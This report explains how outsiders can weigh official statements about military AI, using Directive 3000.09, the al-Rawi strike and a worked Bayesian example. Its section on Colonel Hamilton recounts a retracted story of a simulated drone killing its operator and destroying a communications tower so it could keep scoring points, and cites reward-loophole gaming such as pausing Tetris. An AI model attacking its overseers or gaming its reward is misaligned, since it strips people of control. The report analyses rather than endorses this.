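# How outsiders should weigh official statements about military AI incidents and testing

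## What officials claim about military AI, and what outsiders can see

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, pick what to attack. The public mostly learns how these systems behaved from official statements. In this report, an official statement is a public claim by a defence ministry, a military command, a government official or a contractor, made on the record or through an authorised spokesperson. The people who have to judge these statements are nearly always outsiders, who have no access to classified records, system logs or the people involved.

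Officials are often the only people who know what happened, and they usually have some reason to deny, delay or overstate. Their statements may still be true. Critics, leakers and hostile governments have interests too, and their claims need the same checks.

### Four terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) discusses an early example, the Israeli Harpy, which entered service in the late 1980s. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area, seeks out a radar and crashes into it. Someone decides to launch it, but nobody has to choose which radar it attacks. International forums have not agreed on this or any other definition, according to the Congressional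 Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so two officials can disagree about whether a country owns autonomous weapons even if they agree on every fact about its arsenal.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. An American example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance, and Maven will also suggest which unit should strike and with what munition.

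Human in the loop means that a person must approve each attack. An officer who approves a target on Maven's list after ten seconds, without seeing the underlying imagery, is still in the loop, because the phrase doesn't cover how much the person knew or how long they had. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because people under pressure tend to accept what software recommends, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Automation bias is a good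 reason to ask how a given unit reviewed its targets, but it doesn't establish how that unit reviewed them.

An operational test is a trial under realistic conditions with ordinary users, unlike a demonstration or a developer's own trial. Suppose a company has trained a target-recognition model on vehicles in forests, and its engineers can show it working well there. An operational test would give the model to soldiers in a desert, facing an opponent who uses decoys and jamming. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use almost the same example, a forest-trained model that misidentifies desert vehicles, to illustrate a failure that validation can miss.

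### How far the United States already relies on AI for targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. By the time of the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which started on 28 February 2026, senior officials were saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven's successor to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure covers all targets, however they were selected, so it is only an upper limit on the number AI helped identify. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that Claude, Anthropic's language model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

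Maven began using Claude in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the name "Maven" in a statement which models were running on the day in question.

The public record on autonomous weapons is thinner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department "is not publicly known" to run Claude or any other frontier model in these weapons, which leaves open whether it does. The department wants more autonomy soon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*,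 reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operating capability.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US officials can point to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, to reassure people about autonomous weapons. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that neither version makes clear what the appropriate level is or who determines it.

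The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines autonomous weapons much as above. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or request more input from the operator.

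Several classes of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by attacking equipment;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive uses an example to show where the semi-autonomous class ends. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that an operator sends to hunt for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

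In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's public text does not require a human in the loop. A person may still have approved every attack so far, but the directive is not evidence that this happened in practice.

The directive is stricter on testing. It calls for realistic operational tests against adversaries who adapt, and for further testing when the system changes after its first operational test. It also commits the department to minimising failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon can therefore fulfil an official's promise that it minimises failures even if some unintended attacks occur.

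Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that are not weapons, and it also excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber tools. Maven is software that advises people, so it appears to fall outside the directive too. Congress seems to read the directive this way. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House committee bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Until the directive covers such software, compliance with it is a weak assurance about the AI that the United States is known to use most heavily.

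The directive is also due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, and Oliverio's report of the hearing on 16 September still relied on the 2023 version. For now that is the version to hold officials to, though an unpublished revision may exist, and the same memorandum ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive or to which weapons.

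### What officials claim, and what they are in a position to know

Official statements about military AI make five kinds of claim, and one press briefing can include all of them.

1. An event did or did not happen. The White House figure of 13,000 targets is a claim of this kind, and so is a denial that a strike took place.
2. A particular party was responsible. US officials told *The New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.
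3. AI was or was not involved.
4. A person made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said of the Iran campaign that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".
5. A system performed well in a trial. The accuracy figures in circulation for Maven belong here.

Each needs its own evidence. For example, Cooper's sentence could be true of every strike in the war without settling whether software proposed the target, or whether the person had a real chance of spotting a mistake.

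Who is talking also matters. A ministry's spokesperson typically knows what others have passed up the chain and uses wording that others have cleared. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's head of public affairs approves the release of guidance on how to talk about autonomous weapons. A military command is closer to the event. It should have the strike orders and approvals, and it can question the officers, but its staff may be unable to explain why the software ranked one building above another. The contractor is better placed to explain that because it knows the code and its own trials, but it may know very little about how a unit used the product on a particular night.

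These roles can overlap. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave one of the fullest public accounts of Maven's use in Iran at a conference run by Palantir, which sells the system. He called Maven "revolutionary" there.

It is harder to tell whom an anonymous official speaks for. One who gives a reporter an agreed statement, like the official in the NOTUS story, is speaking for the department. A leaker, who talks without permission, may know more than the spokesperson or may be repeating a rumour. Readers can't tell which unless the reporter describes the person's access.

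### Why AI is harder to check than older weapons

Outsiders have become good at analyzing physical evidence. Satellite images, videos, craters and fragments can show when and where an explosion happened, and sometimes what kind of munition caused it and who operates that munition. This is often enough to test the first two kinds of claim. It helps very little with the third and fourth, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

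Older automated weapons were easier to investigate in one respect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the early ones behave predictably, with simple tracking functions, so if a radar-seeking munition hits a clinic, an investigator can check whether there was a radar nearby. A modern system may have no rule that the investigator could look up and compare with the scene. Some loitering munitions can also, according to the same paper, switch between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which the AI carries it out, and the wreckage would be identical in either mode.

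The evidence that decides such questions is in software and records. Investigators would want the logs, to see what the system detected, what it recommended and what the operator's screen displayed. They would also want the exact software version, since an update can change how a system behaves, and a record of who approved the attack, when, and how long they took. Stanley described commanders picking a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. If the human decision consisted only of that click, its only physical trace is in a computer the military owns.

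| Claim | What outsiders can often find | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Imagery, video, witnesses, damage | Usually the same evidence, plus strike records |
| Who was responsible | Fragments, flight paths, known arsenals | Orders and launch records |
| AI was involved | General statements that a force uses AI | System logs and software version for that strike |
| A person decided | Policy documents, officials' assurances | Approval records, screen contents, time spent |
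| The system did well in a trial | Headline results, promotional video | Test plan, conditions, all the runs including failures |

Armies kept their decisions secret long before AI, but a person who chose a target could later explain why to an inquiry, a court or a journalist. With a machine-learning model, even insiders may be unable to explain its decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe such models as partly opaque, with decisions that people may be unable to interpret or audit with high confidence. Khlaaf said of Minab that outsiders have no way to verify whether a given target was an AI recommendation, and that the nature of large language models makes it hard to establish why they recommended anything. So a command could release complete logs in good faith and still be unable to say what caused an error.

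The logs may also be incomplete. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require covered systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Legislators rarely propose such requirements when they are satisfied with existing records. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. This matters for the fifth kind of claim because the office sets the standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

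For most statements, then, outsiders will never see the deciding evidence and have to work from the wording, the speaker and any physical traces they can observe. The wording comes first, because there is no point in testing a claim the speaker did not make. Next come the speaker's interests, and how far a statement from someone with those interests should change anyone's mind. Claims about trials are good practice, starting with missile defence, where a long record of official test results can be compared with later findings, and then moving to today's autonomous systems. Claims about incidents are harder to judge, and claims that a weapon acted with no human control are harder still. Some of the methods arms-control inspectors have used for decades to check what states say about their own weapons also apply to AI. The last step is to decide how much proof a given purpose demands, and to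 state a conclusion no stronger than the proof supports.

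## Reading the wording: what a statement commits its speaker to

The way to read an official statement is to rewrite it as a list of separate claims, each of which some piece of evidence could settle. In February 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced an air strike in Baghdad. The announcement, as quoted in Dawn's *US strike kills pro-Iran commander in Baghdad* (2024), contains at least four claims:

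1. The United States carried out the strike.
2. The strike killed a commander of Kataeb Hezbollah, a pro-Iran armed group.
3. The commander had helped to plan attacks on US forces and had taken part in them.
4. CENTCOM had "no indications of collateral damage or civilian casualties at this time".

A funeral notice could confirm who died and which group he belonged to, but only intelligence files would settle whether he had planned attacks. The sentence about casualties describes what CENTCOM knew on one evening, so a civilian death would not make it false. A reader who misremembers it as "the US said no civilians died" may accuse CENTCOM of lying if a civilian death is later confirmed.

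### Six kinds of denial

The plainest denial is that the event did not happen. It leaves little open to interpretation, provided that everyone means the same event. The speaker also takes a real risk of being proved wrong. For example, if an air force claims that it flew no aircraft over a town on a particular night, one dated video can disprove it.

A denial of knowledge is much weaker. The speaker reports having no record or indication of something, which may be because it did not happen, because nobody looked, or because the people who knew never told the press office. To prove such a denial false, someone has to show what the speaker knew at the time. After a US strike near Hilla in Iraq in December 2023, CENTCOM stated that there were "no indications that any civilian lives were affected". That may have been true when CENTCOM said it, but a year later the military admitted that the strike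 had more likely than not killed one civilian and injured two. Both statements appear in the strike's entry in *Civilian Casualties*, an archive kept by Airwars, a group that monitors harm in conflicts.

A definitional denial relies on the meaning of a word. "A human made the decision" is true as long as a person approved the strike. Like "human in the loop", it leaves open how much that person knew, how long they had, and whether they could realistically have refused. According to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026), Admiral Cooper's position on Iran is that AI processes large amounts of data while humans keep final authority over targeting. A claim about authority commits the speaker to even less, because a commander can have authority and hardly use it.

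A statement that AI was not to blame for an incident leaves open whether AI was used. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes its headline from unnamed sources, and the headline's claim does not rule out the use of AI. An incident can also have several causes. If a clerk enters an old address, software ranks that address highly and a tired officer approves it, an official can truthfully blame the clerk even if the software also contributed. To refute a claim that AI was not to blame, an outsider would have to show that the software's output contributed to the mistake, which usually requires logs.

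A narrow denial rejects one exact version of an allegation. "We ran no such simulation" is false only if a simulation matched the description, and "such" lets the speaker decide how close the match must be. The denial may not cover a contractor's simulation, or one with a slightly different ending. A narrow denial can still be a fair answer to a narrow allegation. Outsiders can follow up by asking again without the qualifier.

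An official who refuses to comment makes no claim about the event that could prove false. The Pentagon refused to confirm or deny that AI had any role in the school strike, according to Futurism. If officials give an investigation as their reason, outsiders can at least check who is running it, what it covers and whether anyone will publish the findings. They should also ask again later. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria that the Pentagon reviewed a second time after the American broadcaster NPR investigated it. The Pentagon never released the results.

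Spokespeople mix these kinds freely, sometimes within one reply.

### The killing of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft struck seven sites in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was standing a few metres from a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, when a missile hit the car and killed him.

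Later that month Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, gave an interview about Project Maven. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* paraphrases Moore as saying that machine learning had "helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 US air strikes" that night. Moore's directly quoted words are more general: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

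The paraphrase is probably fair, and in a later reply CENTCOM referred to the strikes Moore had described without disputing the account. But the paraphrase doesn't establish that Maven picked out every target. Software can help narrow a long list of candidate sites without contributing anything on some of them. The al-Qaim entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* also cites an unnamed American official who said a few "dynamic targets" had appeared as the mission began, and these may have reached the list by another route. Moore added that Maven helped to find potential targets but not to verify or fire on them.

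Two years later, reporters asked CENTCOM about the case. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the two versions of their joint investigation, quote four statements from CENTCOM's reply.

| The spokesperson's words | What they commit CENTCOM to | What would make them false |
|---|---|---|
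| "a comprehensive internal investigation was conducted" | Someone investigated, and thoroughly | No such file, or a file that skips major questions |
| "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process" | Nobody consulted had seen a sign of AI use | A Maven detection in the papers they held |
| "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" | CENTCOM cannot connect this strike to Moore's account | A target list or log that CENTCOM could consult |
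| "No errors were found in the analysts' vetting process" | The investigators found no error by the analysts | An error recorded in the file |

The reporters had asked whether AI caused the error, but the spokesperson's answer was about whether AI was used. The phrase "at any point in the targeting process" covers every stage, but "no indication" limits the denial to what was known. How much weight the denial deserves therefore depends on how thoroughly anyone had checked for AI use.

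That search may not have examined the software. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and reports that none so far has explored the technology behind the choice of target. For al-Qaim, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists the assessors' sources as intelligence reporting, imagery, open-source reporting and the Iraqi foreign ministry. The unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. "Intelligence reporting" could include Maven's output, and assessors are supposed to identify the causes of harm under the department's rules. Those rules also allow a separate command investigation, which may be what the spokesperson meant by "comprehensive". A legislator could clear up much of this by asking whether the investigators looked at the target's history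 in Maven.

Airwars says "no way of knowing" appears to contradict "no indication". Both can be true if "no indication" means only that nothing turned up. But together they can't amount to a denial that AI was used, because someone who can't find out has no grounds for ruling it out.

"No way of knowing" is also odd because CENTCOM announced at the time that it had hit more than 85 targets, and the Pentagon lists al-Qaim as an American air strike from the same night. The strike was almost certainly one of those CENTCOM counted. The spokesperson may have meant that nobody can tell which of them involved AI. Airwars reads the sentence that way and inserts "as having been targeted using AI" in square brackets, but those words are the reporters' own.

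Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implies that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That may be true, but the records might also be in a system that the press office can't search, or the spokesperson might not have asked. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If analysts were already attaching it in February 2024, "no way of knowing" would be hard to defend.

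The death is much better established than AI's part in it, though the official count has changed. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), from the US-led task force fighting Islamic State, attributed two civilian deaths to that night's strikes near al-Qaim and near al-Mayadeen in Syria, without saying where each person died. The Pentagon's annual report then counted one man killed at al-Qaim and nobody at al-Mayadeen. The Pentagon warns that its figures may differ from those of the task force, which treats all harm as the coalition's joint responsibility. But the task force had blamed both deaths on "a U.S. strike", so the warning doesn't explain why the Pentagon counted one fewer.

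Airwars' own conclusion needs the same reading. The United States has accepted that it killed al-Rawi. Moore, by Bloomberg's account, said that AI had helped with that night's targets. No official has accepted both things about the same strike, and Airwars inferred the connection. Its headline ends in a question mark, and the article says that the investigation "appeared" to identify the first such admission. Two days later The Independent dropped that caution and called it a strike "acknowledged to have been assisted by AI".

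"First" also needs a qualifier, because al-Rawi can be the first only among deaths that the US military has accepted. Citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi reports that in the 2019 Syrian case Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The number of strikes that Maven aided in those years remains classified.

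AI probably helped build the target list that night. Nobody outside knows whether it flagged the target in al-Qaim, and nobody has shown that it caused the death. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander at a target the analysts had identified correctly.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations when he spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, with a human giving the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. After its trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

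Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the society's account of the event, called this "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." His statement commits him to the claims that a simulation took place, that "we" ran it, and that the drone attacked first the operator and then the tower. A log of the run, or a colleague who had worked on it, could have confirmed the story.

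The story went viral, and on 2 June the society added a correction, which is reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added, though he said nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI "in this way (real or simulated)". An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told Air Force Times that the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations".

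The phrase "real or simulated" means the denial can't be read as covering only real tests. "In this way" and "such" still leave room for tests that differed from the one in the story. Both denials also cover only the Air Force, so a contractor or a university could have run something similar without making either false. Stefanek went further and said the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", which a record of a real simulation behind the story would disprove.

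In Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’*, Stefanek said Hamilton's remarks were "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", while Hamilton said he had misspoken. Stefanek's explanation puts the fault on whoever repeated the remarks, whereas Hamilton's means the words themselves were wrong. Hamilton's explanation fits better, because the published passage quotes him as saying "we trained the system" and nothing around it makes that hypothetical.

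The correction is credible because Hamilton was the only known source for the story and was well placed to know whether the test had happened. Once he withdrew the story, there was no other evidence for it, such as a date, a named simulator or a second witness. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) concluded that there was no evidence the incident had occurred as he first described it.

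There is also a technical reason for doubt. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, explained it in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...*. The drone in the story learned by reinforcement, meaning that it tried actions and kept those that earned points. Scharre said that such systems often surprise people, but usually by taking instructions literally or finding a loophole in the scoring. He cited a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Such programs rarely learn that a controller is in their way and attack that person.

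For Hamilton's drone to attack its operator and the tower, programmers would have had to include both in the simulation as things it could destroy, and let it fire without the approval it supposedly needed. The War Zone asked how the drone could fire without approval, and why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks. Someone could have built all this on purpose as a demonstration, but it would be a strange thing to discover by accident in a 2023 weapons test. The account makes sense as a story invented to warn about badly chosen rewards.

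Outsiders still can't rule out that the simulation took place. The War Zone doubted that the Air Force's headquarters press office would know much about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked, especially an entirely virtual one. Stefanek may have been relying on Hamilton, in which case both denials come from the same source. The test wing told reporters who asked for Hamilton that he was unavailable, and the Air Force gave DefenseScoop neither an interview nor further details. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from, though naming its author would have been the easiest way to back up the correction.

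The correction is nonetheless the better-supported account. If the original story were true, Hamilton would have described a real test in public and then lied about it, and everyone else who worked on the simulation would have kept quiet ever since. If the correction is true, he told a hypothetical story as though it had happened, which is a fairly common mistake in public talks. The Air Force had an interest in ending the story, so its denial is weaker evidence than Hamilton's retraction and the technical doubts. Outsiders can fairly write that the simulation probably never took place, though the Air Force has not proved this.

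Many people who would distrust a reassuring statement from the Air Force believed this alarming one, although it also came from an Air Force official. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the statement had confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI. They should have asked for the log of the run before believing it.

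### A checklist for the wording

- Underline the scope words, such as "such", "in this way", "weaponised" and "fully autonomous". Then put the question again without them. If the Air Force has run no "such" simulation, has any simulated drone of its own, or of a contractor's, ever acted against its operator's instructions?
- Check the tense and the date. "At this time" expires quickly. Admiral Cooper's "will always" states a policy, and a reporter with a particular strike in mind still has to ask who approved it and when.
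- Look for missing subjects. "No errors were found" doesn't tell the reader who looked. Products go missing too: Manson told Tech Policy Press that CENTCOM had acknowledged using "a variety of AI tools" in Iran without naming the Maven Smart System.
- Find out whose words they are. The phrase that matters most may be a reporter's paraphrase or an insertion in brackets, and the official can disown it later.
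- Save every version with its date, and ask what prompted each change. The official toll at Hilla went from one dead and two injured in December 2024 to two dead and one injured in the Department of Defense's next annual report. A revision like that may reflect better information, as Hamilton's correction probably did, but a reader who has only the latest version won't know there is anything to ask about.

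## Asking what the speaker gains, and how far to change your mind

How much a statement should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely the speaker was to make it if it were true, compared with how likely if it were false. Outsiders have to guess at both, starting with what the speaker stands to gain or lose. If a command would deny an AI error whether or not one had happened, its denial is very weak evidence.

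### Who gains from what

A defence ministry may deny that a system failed because an admission could bring compensation claims, reveal how the system works or end a programme. It may also overstate what the system can do. Sometimes the aim is to frighten an enemy, as in a plan to deceive the Soviet Union about a series of American missile-defence tests that ended in 1984. More often the aim is to get money. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency that ran Project Maven, said 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. He may have been right, but an agency head who needs funding for a programme will tend to choose the measure that makes it look best.

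Contractors overstate what their products can do to sell them. A Ukrainian drone-maker's claim that its drones had attacked without human control was also good advertising. After an accident, a contractor worries about being blamed, and may say that the operator ignored the manual or used the product in conditions it was never meant for. That can be true, but the contractor often holds the data that would show whether it is.

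A commander whose unit has killed civilians may prefer to blame software, because that makes a court-martial less likely, while officials who want to protect an AI programme may prefer to blame a careless analyst. This makes Semafor's story on the Minab school strike hard to weigh. Its mostly unnamed sources, some of them former military officials, blamed human analysts and said AI was not at fault. Their account does some damage to the armed forces' reputation and none to Maven's. A reader who doesn't know whether a source ever worked on Maven can't tell whether that source was admitting a failure or defending a product.

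A group campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons gains attention when AI kills a civilian, and may be slow to publicise evidence that a person made the mistake.

| Speaker | Reasons to deny or play down | Reasons to claim or overstate | Example of a statement against interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Liability, secrets, a programme at risk | Deterring enemies, winning funds | "The system failed its operational test" |
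| Military command | Protecting officers, hiding methods | Showing that its strikes are fast and precise | "Our officer approved the target without looking at the imagery" |
| Contractor | Lawsuits, lost orders | Sales, investors | "Our software ranked the wrong building first" |
| Critic or campaign group | Evidence that weakens the case for new rules | Attention, donations, new rules | "AI played no part in this death" |
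| Leaker | The leaker's own part in the affair | Winning an internal argument, settling a score | An account that exposes the leaker's own mistake |
| Hostile government | Its own losses, an enemy weapon that worked | Making the enemy look reckless or incompetent | "The strike hit a real military target" |

A statement against the speaker's own interest is more credible because the speaker has less reason to make it if it is false. But an official may admit a small fault to avoid admitting a large one, for example by conceding a "software error" without saying that officers had known about it for months. Outsiders can also misjudge what the speaker's interests are. Blaming the AI seems to hurt a ministry that has spent billions on AI, but it may help the general who approved the strike avoid blame.

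### How far one statement should move you

Bayes' rule turns the two guesses into a change of opinion. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% means 30 chances for and 70 against, so the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves opinion unchanged.

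Suppose a strike has hit the wrong building. The command is known to use decision-support software, and an outsider estimates a 30% chance that AI contributed to the error. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often armed forces deny AI errors that did happen.

| The command's response | Probability if AI contributed | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New probability that AI contributed |
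|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Admits it | 20% | 1% | 20 | 90% |
| Won't comment | 10% | 4% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Admits it, when blaming AI is convenient | 20% | 10% | 2 | 46% |

For the denial, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. Multiplying the old odds of 0.43 by 0.74 gives 0.32, and converting back to a probability (0.32 ÷ 1.32) gives about 24%. The outsider's estimate has fallen by only six points because the command would probably have issued a denial in either case.

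The admission is much more informative because it is 20 times as likely if AI contributed as if it did not, which is why statements against interest are valuable. But this depends on how rarely a command would blame AI falsely. If blaming a software fault would get a general out of trouble, the chance of a false admission might rise from 1% to 10%, and the same admission would raise the probability that AI contributed only to 46%. (The command would then also deny AI's role less often when AI had not contributed, because the responses in that column can't add up to more than 100%.) Convenience might also make true admissions more common. If their chance rose from 20% to 40%, with false admissions still at 10%, the probability would be 63%.

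Since the numbers are guesses, it helps to try a range of them. With any likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 1, the outsider's estimate after the denial is between 18% and 30%, so the exact ratio matters little. After the admission, the estimate could be anywhere from 46% to 90%, so a reporter who gets an admission should find out who benefits from blaming the software before writing the story.

Past behaviour can make the guesses less arbitrary. One reversal, like CENTCOM's over the Hilla strike, isn't enough to estimate a percentage, but a list of a command's early denials and how each turned out could be. A speaker can honestly deny knowing about an incident whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio for that statement is closer to 1 than for a flat denial.

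### Counting a source once

A second piece of evidence can multiply the odds again, but only if it adds information. Two sources are independent when neither got its information from the other or from someone the reader has already counted.

Suppose an unnamed official describes an AI failure, and the account is three times as likely if the failure happened as if it did not. Starting from 30%, that raises the probability of the failure to 56%. If three outlets then run the story and all of them spoke to the same official, the probability is still 56%. A reader who multiplies the odds by three for each outlet ends up at 92%, which would be correct if three officials had each seen the failure themselves.

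Readers should calculate each new likelihood ratio given the evidence already counted. When a second story relies on the same official as the first, they should ask how likely that second story was, given the first, if the failure happened and if it did not. An official who briefs one reporter will probably brief others in either case, so the second ratio is close to 1. The extra stories have some value because another newsroom may have checked that the official exists and holds the job described, but they add almost nothing about whether the official is right.

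An outsider should also treat denials as a single source when a ministry, a command and a contractor all base them on one internal inquiry. Sources can overlap in part. Two officers who watched the same screen are separate witnesses to what it displayed, but if the display was wrong, both will be wrong about what happened.

### When talk is cheap, and when silence is bad news

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) examines what a listener can learn from someone with a stake in the listener's decision. It studies cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. In the model, an expert who knows a fact can send any message, and the listener then acts on it. The expert wants the listener to go somewhat further than the listener would if fully informed.

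Their main worked example can be put in military terms. A contractor knows its drone's reliability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A legislator wants to set a budget, on a scale of 0 to 100, that matches the reliability, but the contractor wants it 5 points higher. Exact reports fail because a contractor whose drone scores 60 would report 65, the legislator would learn to subtract 5, and the contractor would then add more.

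Vague reports can be credible, though. Suppose the contractor can only call the drone "poor" (below about 13), "fair" (13 to 47) or "good" (above 47), and the legislator sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is 7, 30 or 73. A contractor whose drone scores 40 wants a budget of 45. Honestly calling it "fair" brings 30, which is closer to 45 than the 73 that "good" would bring. The contractor has no reason to exaggerate, because even the smallest exaggeration available raises the budget too far.

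The further apart the two sides' aims are, the less the contractor can credibly tell the legislator. In this example, once the contractor wants 25 points more than the legislator would give, nothing it says is informative. A contractor that wants as much money as it can get is well past that point. Its unsupported praise of its product should not change the legislator's opinion unless something would make a false claim harmful to the contractor. A warranty in the contract, testimony under oath, and the release of data that other people can check all do this.

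Economists who study silence start from a different assumption, that the speaker can hide evidence but can't fake it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that silence then reveals bad news. If each contractor had an audited trial score of 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, all equally common, and none published it, buyers would assume the average, 70. Contractors with 80 or 90 would therefore publish. Buyers would then expect a silent contractor to have 60 on average, so those with 70 would publish, and then those with 60. Only contractors with 50 would have no reason to publish, so buyers could infer that score from silence.

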